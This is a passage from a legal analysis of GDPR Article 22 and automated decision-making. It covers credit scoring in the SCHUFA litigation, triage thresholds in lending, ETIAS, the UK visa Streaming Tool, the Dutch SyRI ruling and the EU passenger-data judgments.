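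The CJEU assumed in all these answers that Article 22 applied. An agency that does not want to give such explanations therefore has a good reason to argue that its score was not a decision, and many of the later cases are about this argument.

### German and Austrian courts ask for a particular refusal

The woman in the SCHUFA case won in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025. TeamBank said it had also considered her income and debts, and that the score was one of many factors. PPC Land reports that the court applied Article 22 anyway. TeamBank requested the special scorecard for every application, and a lender has little reason to commission its own unless it intends to rely on the results.

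The court required the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA. SCHUFA must tell the woman which data it used, rank them by influence and explain why they led to a high-risk classification, though it may keep its formulas secret. The court permitted an appeal.

Other German courts disagree about how much a claimant has to prove. PayTechLaw describes three regional courts that required fairly little. In May 2024 the Leipzig court ruled that an abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough. The Bamberg court relied on letters from banks and on the fact that companies pay for scores, and awarded the claimant €1,000. The Bayreuth court presumed that a SCHUFA score determines what lenders do unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded €3,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal in all three cases.

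The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg have required specific evidence that the score determined a particular decision. They point out that consumer credit law requires lenders to consider other matters, such as income and assets. In July 2025, the Munich court refused to stop SCHUFA from scoring a claimant who had not shown that any decision rested mainly on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). Another Bavarian ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), also held that it is not enough that a score might have influenced a decision.

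The reference to consumer credit law is only moderately convincing. A bank can be required to look at income and still give it no weight after seeing a low score, just as a clerk can have formal authority and never use it.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the stricter view in a judgment of 11 June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and its software could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments to customers with poor scores. The data protection authority ordered the agency that supplied the score to explain it, and a lower court upheld the order because it considered such scores generally decisive for the agency's clients. The agency objected to having to give explanations merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof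 agreed that such a possibility was too vague a basis, and set the ruling aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had taken a particular decision about this man.

An argument for the strict view is that Article 22 requires a significant effect, and a score that nobody acts on has probably done little harm to the person scored. But the strict view also brings back part of the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. The customer has to show that the score was decisive before the agency must explain it, while the evidence is in the retailer's systems. A customer who sees only that the invoice option is missing may not even know that anyone checked a score.

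The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants the law to treat credit scores as in principle decisive for the companies that use them. It also wants companies that refuse a contract or offer worse terms because of a score to tell the customer what the score was, who calculated it and what part it played. The second measure would probably help more, because it would give customers the evidence that the strict courts ask for.

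Higher courts may still settle the disagreement. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a SCHUFA case on 18 June 2026, and its judges leaned towards the narrow view that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision, according to Ad Hoc News (2026). They scheduled their ruling for 21 October. In *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, Kellner and Legath (2025) note a further request to the CJEU about automated credit scoring.

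### The UK regulator's draft definition

The UK regulator, the ICO, starts from a wider definition. Its draft guidance of March 2026 describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may "impact or influence actions taken" or engage a person's rights. Many more scores may influence a lender than play a determining role in what the lender decides.

The ICO gives the example of a video service that recommends programmes based on what a customer has watched, and it treats the choice of programmes as a solely automated decision. The special rules do not apply, but only because such a recommendation typically has no significant effect. This is close to Davis and Schwemer's approach, in which nearly every output can be a decision and its effect determines whether the law restricts it.

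The draft is less clear about outputs that a human then considers. In the example of the employee who is often late, the ICO considers only the manager's warning and finds meaningful human involvement. It does not ask whether the clocking-in system's flag was an earlier decision. It may not have needed to, since the system only checked the number of late arrivals against a set number. The answer might be different for a credit score.

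When an organisation's similar decisions affect some people significantly and others hardly at all, the ICO also advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably tell the two groups apart. A credit agency that does not know which clients use its score as a cut-off could sensibly do the same.

### One score at two banks

A supporting system is supposed to leave the decision to a human. After SCHUFA, whether it does so depends partly on how another organisation uses its output, which the system's maker may not control. An agency can send the same score of 540 to two banks. Bank A refuses nearly everyone below 550, while bank C reads the whole file and often lends anyway. The agency's calculation is probably a decision when the score goes to bank A and advice when it goes to bank C.

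Making the score more transparent does not remove this difference. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 that uses 12 published factors, including the age of a person's oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries. Customers can now understand their scores more easily, but the factors do not show how much weight a particular bank gives the score.

Banks can influence whether their use of a score counts as an automated decision. PayTechLaw warns that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22, and advises banks that want to avoid this to document how much weight they give the score and what else they considered. These records help only if they describe what clerks actually do. A form with boxes for income, assets and "overall assessment" is little evidence that clerks weighed those factors if every applicant with a score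 below 550 is refused.

If banks A and C both refuse the borrower, she may be entitled to an explanation of the score from the agency because of A's refusal but not because of C's. This difference can be hard for her to discover, since the two refusal letters may be worded identically.

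## Triage that leaves some people without a human reviewer

In a triaging system, the score can also determine whether anyone sees a file at all. The dispute over how heavily a clerk relies on a score applies only to files that a clerk sees.

### Two thresholds and three routes

Such a system needs a score and one or two thresholds. With two, the software refuses everyone below the lower threshold, approves everyone at or above the upper one, and sends the people in between to a human. With one, it handles everybody on one side of the line by itself. The usual reason is economy, because staff can then spend their time on borderline cases, where judgement should make the most difference. (Other triaging systems, such as a former British tool for visa applications, leave every case to an official and change only how closely the official looks.)

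Suppose the bank in the loan example receives 10,000 applications in a month. Of the applicants, 2,500 score below 500, 2,000 score between 500 and 549, 2,500 score between 550 and 599, and 3,000 score 600 or more. A clerk takes five minutes to read a file.

| The bank's policy | Refused by software | Read by a clerk | Approved by software | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse below 500, approve from 600 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 375 |
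| Refuse below 550, approve from 600 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 208 |
| Approve from 600, no automatic refusals | 0 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 583 |
| Refuse below 500, no automatic approvals | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0 | 625 |

If the bank raises the lower threshold from 500 to 550, the software refuses the woman who scored 540 instead of sending her file to a clerk, who might learn of her employer's bankruptcy. The change saves the bank 167 hours of reading. If clerks used to approve 30% of the 2,000 people who scored between 500 and 549, 600 people lose a loan they would have got. Clerks would have refused the other 1,400 anyway, but now nobody reads their files.

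The share of refusals that software makes alone is more informative than the number of applications clerks review, because the bank can truthfully say under all four policies that its clerks review thousands a month. If clerks also refuse 30% of the people who score between 550 and 599, software alone makes 54% of all refusals when the lower threshold is 500 and 86% when it is 550.

The number of people in each group can change even if the bank keeps its thresholds at 500 and 600. Suppose a recession lowers every score by 50 points, and 1,800 of the 3,000 people the software previously approved had scored below 650. The software now refuses 4,500 people instead of 2,500 and approves 1,200 instead of 3,000. The clerks read 4,300 files, only 200 fewer than before, so they could not tell from their workload that automatic refusals had risen by 80%.

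### The whole process or each person

Is this bank's lending solely automated? This is the problem of selective automation, the first complication in *Is That Your Final Decision?*.

The bank's lawyer would want to consider the process as a whole. Under the first policy, clerks with full authority read 45% of the files, so it sounds odd to call the process solely automated. Some of the bank's duties do apply to the process rather than the individual case. An impact assessment covers a whole system, and the bank has to give notice under Article 13 before it knows which route an applicant will take.

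The wording of Article 22 favours assessing each person's decision separately, because it gives "the data subject" a right concerning "a decision" that affects "him or her". A clerk's careful reading of one application does not help another applicant whom the software refuses. Judging the process as a whole would also require a minimum share of human reviews, which Article 22 does not set. The bank could meet such a minimum by sending its clerks obvious approvals.

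The individual reading is therefore better. The ICO adopts this reading in its draft guidance, where it expects reviewers to meet its criteria every time they make a decision about a person.

The results near the threshold can be odd. If the bank relies on the contract exception, an applicant who scores 499 and is refused by the software can demand that a human review her case. An applicant who scores 501 and is refused by a clerk after five minutes has no such right, provided the clerk's involvement was meaningful. The first applicant may end up with the more careful review. If the two refusal letters are identical, neither applicant knows which route their case took. In her Jotwell review, Hildebrandt warns that presorting in largely invisible back-end systems may deprive people of both human judgement and an effective chance to contest the outcome.

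### ETIAS and Norway's automatic approvals

An authority can avoid automatic refusals by using only the upper threshold. The EU has designed its European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) this way. Under ETIAS, travellers who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists, will have to fill in an online form and, in most cases, pay €20 before visiting any of 30 European countries.

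ETIAS is not operating yet. Palmiotto (2024) expected it to start in mid-2025. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the European Commission later planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, then postponed it without setting a new date. The system depends on the EU's new biometric border checks, which have caused long queues at some airports. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) called the delay indefinite. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported on 17 October that a 2026 launch was now unlikely.

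The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) already sets out the routes. The central system first checks that the form is complete and that the applicant has paid any fee due. It then compares the application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. A match, such as a stolen passport, an arrest warrant, an earlier visa refusal or a past overstay, is called a hit. If there are no hits, the system issues the authorisation automatically.

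If there is a hit, staff in the ETIAS Central Unit have up to 12 hours to check whether the data match. If the only hit is false, they delete it and the system automatically issues the authorisation. If the data do match, or doubts about the applicant's identity remain, the case goes to the responsible member state's national unit. Applications with a yes to one of the form's background questions, and no other hit, go straight to that unit. An official there decides whether to issue the authorisation, so the system never refuses an application automatically.

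An approval after a false hit is hard to classify. A person has worked on the file, but only to check a match. Nobody has considered whether the traveller poses a risk, though assessing that risk is the purpose of the authorisation.

What counts as a hit also depends on the applicant's legal position. For certain family members of EU citizens, the system does not check for past overstays. A woman's past overstay would trigger a hit if she applied as an ordinary tourist, but not if she applied as the wife of an EU citizen under these rules.

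Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, has used a similar arrangement for much weightier decisions. Palmiotto reports that the country's Directorate of Immigration automated the processing of family immigration and citizenship applications. The software completes only the cases that end in approval, and a caseworker assesses the rest.

These arrangements prevent refusals that no human has considered, but delays and wrong approvals can still harm applicants. Which? reports that most ETIAS applications should take minutes, but that some could take up to 14 days if the authorities need more information, or 30 if they require an interview. A traveller whose details resemble those of somebody on a watchlist may get the authorisation after the flight has left. Wrong approvals can do harm because authorities can annul or revoke the authorisation later. The damage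 would be greater in a residence case, where the person may already have given up a home and a job elsewhere.

Caseworkers also see only the files that the software did not approve, and those who know this may start out suspicious. The Kentucky bail study gives reason to take that possibility seriously, because a recommendation there changed judges' decisions even when it gave them little new information about the defendant. A rule that only humans may refuse offers little protection if caseworkers treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

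### Systems that reject

Many hiring tools do the opposite and automate rejections, as the ICO found in *Recruitment rewired*. This changes who is harmed by mistakes. When software wrongly approves a loan, the borrower defaults and the bank loses money, so the bank has a reason to look for such errors and the data to find them. When software wrongly refuses a loan, most of the harm falls on the applicant, and the bank never learns that she would have repaid. The bank could learn something by giving clerks a random sample of the refused files, without the scores, and counting how many they would approve. Without such a sample, it has little idea how many applicants its lower threshold wrongly excludes.

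Automating only approvals, as ETIAS does, works for travel authorisations because there is no quota, so approving one traveller takes nothing from another. When an employer has a fixed number of interview slots, each automatic invitation leaves one fewer for the other applicants. Suppose a firm has 50 slots, its software invites the 40 highest-scoring of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the other 960 applications. A human has then considered every rejection, but the recruiter has only ten slots left and must reject about 99% of those 960 people, however good they are. By filling 40 slots, the software has ruled out interviews for 40 people whom the recruiter might have preferred.

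Automating only favourable outcomes therefore protects applicants much less when they compete for a fixed number of places or a fixed budget, as with social housing, university admissions and some grants.

### Does Article 22 cover good news?

If Article 22 covered only unfavourable decisions, neither Norway's automatic approvals nor those planned for ETIAS would fall under it. The main argument for a wider reading is that Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive includes the word "adverse" and Article 22 does not. Veale and Binns, as Palmiotto quotes them, take this as a sign that the legislator wanted the GDPR to cover effects "regardless of their valence".

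The comparison has some force because the EU adopted both laws on the same day in April 2016, as parts of one reform, which makes an oversight less likely. Other texts also treat approvals as decisions with legal effects. In the preamble to the ETIAS Regulation, the European Parliament and Council call a travel authorisation a "decision". In its draft, the ICO gives "approving or refusing" access to a public service, benefit or licence as an example of a legal effect.

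But this comparison is weaker evidence than it first seems. Article 11 of the Directive applies "adverse" only to legal effects, and not to decisions that "significantly" affect a person. Since its drafters did not consistently limit the rule to bad outcomes, it is risky to infer a deliberate plan from one word. Recital 71 of the GDPR also illustrates its rule on automated decisions with the "automatic refusal" of a credit application. The safeguards in Article 22(3) suit refusals best, because a traveller who receives an authorisation has little reason to contest it.

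Because Article 22 is a prohibition, the wider reading also oddly requires a lender that automates approvals and sends every possible refusal to a clerk to find an exception for the approvals, even though nobody is complaining about them. The EU law that prescribes automatic approval for ETIAS largely meets the exception for decisions authorised by law, as long as it also contains suitable safeguards. An ordinary lender would have to rely on the exceptions for contract or consent.

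Even so, the wider reading is more convincing, mainly because an outcome can be both good and bad for the same person. A bank can approve a loan but charge very high interest. In one of the ICO's examples, software decides both whether someone gets a benefit and how much, so a claimant could be approved for too little to cover the rent. If only adverse decisions counted, somebody would have to classify such outcomes before anyone knew which rights applied. That would usually be the organisation that made the decision, which would have an interest in calling the outcome favourable.

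It is also unclear which of the two laws applies to ETIAS. Palmiotto points out that risk assessments may fall under the Law Enforcement Directive when authorities use them to assess security threats, and that the ETIAS Regulation does not clearly separate enforcing migration law from enforcing criminal law. If the Directive governed an automatic approval, a purely favourable legal effect would not trigger Article 11, because that article refers to an "adverse" legal effect.

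Even if Article 22 covered favourable decisions, it would do little about biased approvals. Suppose software approves applicants from one district within minutes and sends similar applicants from another to a caseworker. The approved applicants would have rights under Article 22 that they don't need. The others waited longer, perhaps for a discriminatory reason, but a human decided their cases, so Article 22 would help them only if the routing was itself a decision with a significant effect.

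### Effects that happen and effects that might have

Binns and Veale also ask whether possible effects are enough to make a decision significant, or only realised ones, which is separate from whether the effects are good or bad. Suppose a bank's software checks 10,000 accounts for fraud overnight, freezes 20 and leaves the other 9,980 alone. According to the ICO's draft, freezing an account can be a significant decision because of its impact on the person's finances. The other customers could also have lost access to their money through the same check, but they noticed no effect.

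The bank has made 20 significant decisions if only actual effects count, but 10,000 if possible effects count. Counting possible effects would also bring many more people in the lending example under Article 22, because the software could have refused any of the 10,000 applicants, including the 4,500 whose files it sent to clerks. If the sorting is a decision, all 10,000 were subject to one that could have had a significant effect. It would then matter much less whether a court looked at the whole process or at each person.

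Article 22 refers to a decision that "produces" legal effects or "affects" someone, which suggests effects that actually occur. The European guidelines are broader because, as Palmiotto summarises them, they cover decisions with the "potential" to affect someone significantly. The Austrian judgment is closer to the narrow reading, since it required a specific refusal before an agency had to explain its score.

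The Dutch court in the SyRI case took a position between the two. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the court considered both the submission of a risk report and its inclusion in a register to be significant for the person concerned. On this view, being flagged can already be an effect on someone, even if nobody has yet cut their benefits. But the court's finding does not extend to people whom the system checked without producing a report.

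A rule based only on realised effects is hard to reconcile with a prohibition, because the bank would find out whether the prohibition applied only after freezing somebody's account. The bank also has to give notice and assess the impact before the check runs, when it can know only what the check might do. A right to contest, however, is of little use to a customer whose account works as usual. A sensible approach would consider possible effects for the duties that come before a decision and realised effects for the remedies that come after it. But Article 22 has a single phrase for both, and a court may be reluctant to give it two meanings.

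The ICO's draft advice offers a practical answer, which is to apply the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can reliably tell which people are significantly affected. It refers to people who "will experience" such effects, which is closer to actual effects than to possible ones, but the organisation bears the risk of predicting them wrongly. A decision that matters little to most people may matter a great deal to a child or somebody else at risk.

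In the fraud check, the bank can easily identify the 20 frozen accounts, but it cannot easily tell how seriously the freeze affects each customer. A freeze may only inconvenience someone with a second account, but it may leave someone else unable to pay rent due the next morning. The bank should therefore offer the safeguards to all 20. When the bank makes small changes to thousands of customers' credit limits, the serious cases are harder to identify, because it may not know whose budget depends on the difference. It would then have to offer the safeguards to all of those customers. This need not cost much, since the bank can send everyone a standard notice and customers who are content with the result have little reason to ask for a review.

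The ICO's advice is easier to follow in the UK than it would be in the EU. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the regulator's description of the recent British reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". If a British bank treats too many of its decisions as significant, it only has to offer more people an explanation and a review, apart from a few restrictions such as those on sensitive data. An EU bank would also need one of the three exceptions for each extra decision.

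## Triage that sets how closely a human looks

A triaging system can leave every decision to a human and still treat people very differently, by determining who reads a file, how long that person has to read it, or how deep the investigation goes. The system itself doesn't refuse any applicant, so Article 22 seems not to apply.

Suppose the bank has clerks read all its loan applications, but its software gives them three minutes for some files and fifteen for others. The longer slot helps the woman whose employer went bankrupt if the clerk uses it to phone her, but hurts her if the clerk uses it to look for more reasons to refuse. The effect on her depends on why the software gave her fifteen minutes and what the clerk knows about the reason.

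### Assigning work and marking suspects

Triage in the EU Settlement Scheme was close to ordinary workload allocation. Its software sent complex applications to more senior caseworkers. A gap in someone's record of residence makes a case harder to decide, but it does not suggest that the applicant is lying. If the software wrongly treats an application as complex, the applicant may wait longer but gets a more experienced caseworker.

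A flag for suspected fraud is a claim about the applicant. The official opens the file already doubting her, and she may never learn that she had to overcome that doubt. Palmiotto's taxonomy therefore separates triage from suspicion.

A triage tool can allocate work or produce suspicion. What it sorts by and what the official sees are better guides to which it does than its name. Sorting cases by language or document type allocates work, while sorting them by how often similar people broke the rules in the past produces suspicion. Showing the result to the official passes that suspicion on.

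### Red, amber and green visa applications

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with software called the Streaming Tool. Staff entered each application, and the tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate it green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). An officer then decided every case. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described this process in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017).

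Amber and red cases needed more scrutiny, which could include verifying documents or phoning an applicant's employer. The ratings were sensitive to small changes. When staff in Croydon temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber.

The Home Office (2020) said it combined a list of nationalities with other criteria to find cases for greater scrutiny. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), however, a listed nationality meant an automatic red rating. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the department kept the list and the method secret. It argued that publishing them would help people manipulate the system and damage relations with other countries. British equality law normally forbids officials to treat people worse because of their nationality,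 but a minister can authorise a "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed countries.

The inspectors collected figures on visit visas in Croydon for January and February 2017. The minutes in this table assume a seven-hour working day:

| Rating | Target per officer per day | Minutes per decision | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 5.6 | 13,560 | 96.36% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 3,662 | 81.08% |
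| Red | 25 | 16.8 | 6,421 | 48.59% |

The gap in outcomes between green and red applications does not prove that the colours influenced the officers. If the tool predicted well, officers would have refused more red applications even without seeing the rating. A red rating did not mean automatic refusal, since almost half of those applicants got their visas. For settlement applications, officers in Croydon granted 72.22% of red applications and only 62.5% of amber ones, which suggests they did not simply follow the colours.

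The way managers supervised the work is better evidence of influence. Bolt was worried about confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and discount the rest. Managers mainly checked anomalous decisions, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one. There were more than 3,600 of these in the two months, or over 700 for each of the five managers in post. Officers who followed the rating did not face this check. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating, which they had otherwise described as only an indicator of risk.

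Bolt (2020) looked at the tool again in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*. By then an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when no adverse information had come up. Under the internal guidance, "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". Inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officers judged each green one on its merits, because daily targets were high, checks were few, and staff in Croydon put the grant rate at 99.5%. The process was therefore closest to automation when green applications were granted.

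### "Only used to allocate applications"

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group of technology lawyers, challenged the tool in court. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

The claimants argued that the ratings did contribute to decisions. The minister had authorised only closer examination of some nationalities. The claimants' barristers say in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that officials were more sceptical of applicants with higher risk scores and took longer to decide their cases. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove cited the 2017 inspection as finding that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". This overstated the finding, since Bolt had written only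 of a risk that it would become one, and the Home Office had strongly rebutted even that. Foxglove also complained that the department had not carried out the required data protection impact assessment.

No court ruled on the legal challenge. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and that officials would not consider nationality in the meantime. The lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory. The change took effect on 7 August, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

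The department was right about who signed the decisions, but its defence was incomplete because officers saw the colour and the colour determined which decision, grant or refusal, needed a manager's approval. The rating therefore served as advice as well as a way to distribute work, which makes the tool a supporting system as well as a triaging one. The defence would have been much stronger if the software had sent files to different teams without showing anyone the rating, and if granting and refusing had required the same approvals in every team.

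Article 22 would probably not have helped a refused applicant with a red rating much, because an officer with authority to grant the visa had up to 15 minutes for the file and granted it almost half the time. The claimants relied instead on equality law and on the rule that public decisions must be rational.

### Complexity in place of risk

The replacement was at first much closer to allocation. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, sets out four questions that staff asked from August 2020:

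- Had the applicant travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the last five years?
- Would the trip cost the applicant no more than 10% of their stated annual income?
- Had the applicant or their sponsor been in work for the past two years?
- Would the visit last less than a month?

Applicants who met at least three of these conditions went to a junior decision maker. The others counted as complex and went to a more senior one.

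The list of nationalities came back in October 2021, and a partly automated database followed in November. When Neal inspected the system a little over a year later, the Home Office supplied 42 profiles for routing applications. Together they covered 21 nationalities, and 41 of them sent people to the complex queue. One profile applied to everyone of a particular nationality who sought a six-month visit visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. It prescribed no specific checks, and inspectors had difficulty seeing how it dealt with the risk. The department answered that sending these applications to a more senior officer was itself extra scrutiny.

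"Complex" had thus come to cover both applicants with, for example, an expensive trip and no travel history, and applicants from groups that the department distrusted. Neal found that officers generally decided applications on their merits and that the routing seemed to identify complexity accurately, but complex applications took longer. A senior manager had called the process "legally bulletproof", yet ten of the 45 equality assessments behind the system were past their review dates.

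### How unequal checks create their own evidence

An authority might justify closer scrutiny of one group by pointing to its record. That record depends partly on where the authority has looked.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, 5% of whom break a rule. Inspectors check a random 10% of group A and a random 60% of group B, and they notice every breach among the people they check.

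| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who break the rule | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Breaches found | 50 | 300 |
| Recorded breaches, as a share of the group | 0.5% | 3% |
| Breaches found per check | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the authority trains a model on these records and treats everyone without a recorded breach as compliant. The model will rate people in group B as six times as risky as people in group A. If the authority divides its 7,000 checks in proportion to predicted risk, group A gets 1,000 and group B gets 6,000, as before. Next year's records will look the same and seem to confirm the model.

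The imbalance grows if the authority checks the riskiest people first. All 7,000 checks then go to the 10,000 people in group B, where inspectors find 350 breaches. They find none in group A because they no longer look there. The old division of checks also found 350 breaches, so a manager who counts only breaches will think the system works as well as before.

The authority can avoid this problem by counting breaches per check, as in the last row of the table. This works here because inspectors chose people at random within each group. If they first picked the people who looked most suspicious, the rates would no longer be comparable, so the authority also needs a random sample chosen without the model. Checking 500 random people from each group would find about 25 breaches in each.

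The feedback loop that JCWI alleged in the visa system was harder to break. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes JCWI as saying that "biased enforcement and visa statistics reinforce which countries stay on the list". A nationality could be listed for a high number of "adverse events", which UK Human Rights Blog says included refused visas as well as overstaying. A red rating made refusal more likely, and each refusal then counted against later applicants from the same country.

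A refusal is worse evidence of risk than a breach found by an inspector, because it is an official's judgement. Suppose that applicants from two countries are equally strong, but one country is rated green and the other red. Officers refuse 5% of the green applicants and 15% of the red ones because the red rating makes them sceptical. Dividing refusals by files read would not correct for this, since the officers read every file. The Home Office would need an outcome that did not depend on its own suspicion, such as whether visitors left on time, but it can observe that only for people it let in. It would help more to have some officers decide a sample of files without seeing the rating.

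The department did not publish the data, so the strength of the loop in practice is unknown. According to Neal, the later list was based on asylum claims and on refusals under particular rules on false statements and deception. This is a narrower and better measure than all refusals, but the loop may have survived in a weaker form, because officials who verify more bank statements from one country will also find more forged ones.

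### Couples who give notice of marriage

The Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages casts suspicion on couples more directly, and a red result can lead to interviews and home visits. Under the Immigration Act 2014, an investigation extends the notice period before the wedding from 28 to 70 days, and a couple who do not cooperate cannot marry under that notice.

An official, not the software, decides whether a marriage is a sham. But a genuine couple may have good reason to treat a red result as significant in itself. By the time an official concludes that their marriage is genuine, they may have had to postpone their wedding and answer questions about their private life. A caseworker may also consider the risk assessment again in a later residence application.

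Accusations can do far more damage. Palmiotto cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system assessed families' risk but did not take the final decision. Thousands of families went into debt as a result, and authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes.

### What the SyRI court decided and left open

A case about SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud detection system, gave a court the chance to decide what legal effect a flag has. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes a process with humans at two points. A public foundation linked files from tax, benefits and other authorities, replaced people's names with codes, and compared the data with a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more for less probable ones, and a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. Analysts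 at the labour inspectorate then examined the hits and removed mistaken ones. If a person still seemed worth investigating, the minister sent a risk report to the participating authorities, which decided what to do.

The campaigners who sued the state argued that a SyRI report was an automated decision because removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The state denied this and added that SyRI would fall within the exceptions to Article 22 in any case.

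The court found a significant effect but no legal one. The authorities could keep a report for two years, and the police and prosecutors could obtain it on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about it. It made no difference to the court that a report might never lead to an investigation and could not be the sole basis for a sanction.

The Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, without deciding whether SyRI made automated decisions or whether any exception applied. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret even from the judges, so they could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The analysts' review did not change the outcome, because their method was secret too.

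The judges also considered whether the checks could be self-confirming. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the law required them to report their results so that the ministry could improve the model. The claimants argued that extra investigations there turn up extra irregularities and so confirm the districts' reputation. The court did not accept that targeting these districts was always disproportionate. But it saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example about low social status or an immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards were enough.

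The ruling stopped SyRI but did not ban risk profiles. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the ruling's immediate effects are limited because the court tied its reasoning to the circumstances of the case. The ruling is still a useful precedent for people who have been flagged, since they can challenge a system under the right to private life without first proving that a flag is a decision.

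### Outcomes that disappear before a human looks

In all these systems, an official was formally free to reach any result. Binns and Veale's fourth complication concerns processes in which an earlier step removes some outcomes before the human chooses.

Suppose the bank lends €10,000 for a year at 6%, 9% or 12%. Its software hides the 6% rate from the clerk when an applicant scores below 600. The clerk reads the application of the woman who scored 540, considers her employer's bankruptcy, and gives her 9%, the better of the two rates on the screen. She pays €900 in interest instead of €600. The clerk was meaningfully involved in choosing between 9% and 12%, but no human considered her for 6%, and the clerk may not know that rate exists.

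A human made the final decision, but software alone withheld the 6% offer. The SCHUFA judgment supports looking at that earlier step as well as the final one, because an automated step can count as a decision if it plays a determining role in what follows. Here the automated step completely settled one part of the outcome.

The hidden offer depends on an evaluation of one applicant, which is the kind of processing that Article 22 is about. Every organisation also limits what its staff may offer, but those limits apply to everyone and come from a manager who can be asked to justify them. If the bank had no 6% loans at all, nobody would call the clerk's choice automated.

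Foreclosure can also be partial. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red visa application, so granting one took more effort than refusing it. Delay can have a similar effect. If a trader needs a visa for a fair on 10 March and an application in the complex queue is approved on 12 March, the trader misses the fair despite the favourable decision. An auditor should therefore ask whether the reviewer knew about the missing outcome and could restore it in time and without unusual effort. If not, the review does not cover that outcome, even if the reviewer considers the others carefully.

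### The case for sorting a heavy caseload

The British visa service processed about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016. Despite his criticisms, Bolt thought it sensible to divide them into segments.

At Croydon's target speeds, the 23,643 visit visa applications of early 2017 needed about 542 officer-days. Giving each of them as much time as a red application would have taken 946 days, or 74% more. Spreading the same 542 days evenly would have given each applicant just under ten minutes, about four minutes more for the easy cases and about seven less for the difficult ones. Equal time is not obviously fairer if a first-time applicant with complicated finances needs more of it than a frequent visitor with a simple trip.

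Sorting can also match cases to staff with the right skills, as in the EU Settlement Scheme, and it lets applicants with simple cases get answers sooner. The EU plans to combine profiling with human decisions in its Visa Information System. Palmiotto reports that an algorithm will apply risk indicators, but a caseworker will process every application.

This is a good argument for sorting by difficulty but a weaker one for sorting by nationality. The Home Office did without nationality sorting for over a year, although the pandemic had sharply reduced applications during that time. The argument also assumes that staff give the time they save to difficult cases. In Istanbul, the daily average peaked in November 2016 at 137 decisions per officer, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes each. An office under that much pressure may use triage to get through its queue without examining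 any application more closely.

### The EU Court's rules for air passengers

The Court of Justice has examined the automated flagging of suspects most fully in cases about air passengers, where it did not rely on Article 22. Airlines collect booking data such as itineraries, contact details and payment methods. Under a 2016 EU directive, they send these passenger name records to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the records with databases and preset criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match individually before passing it on.

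In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the Court considered a planned agreement to send passenger data to Canada. The Court required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and to identify people who might be under reasonable suspicion. A human had to re-examine any positive result before the authorities took a measure against the passenger.

The Court went further in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about the directive. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 the human reviews had rejected at least five out of every six people the software had identified. To a statistician this is unsurprising, because even a good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. To the Court it showed how much depended on the review. It upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it:

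- The criteria must be set in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.
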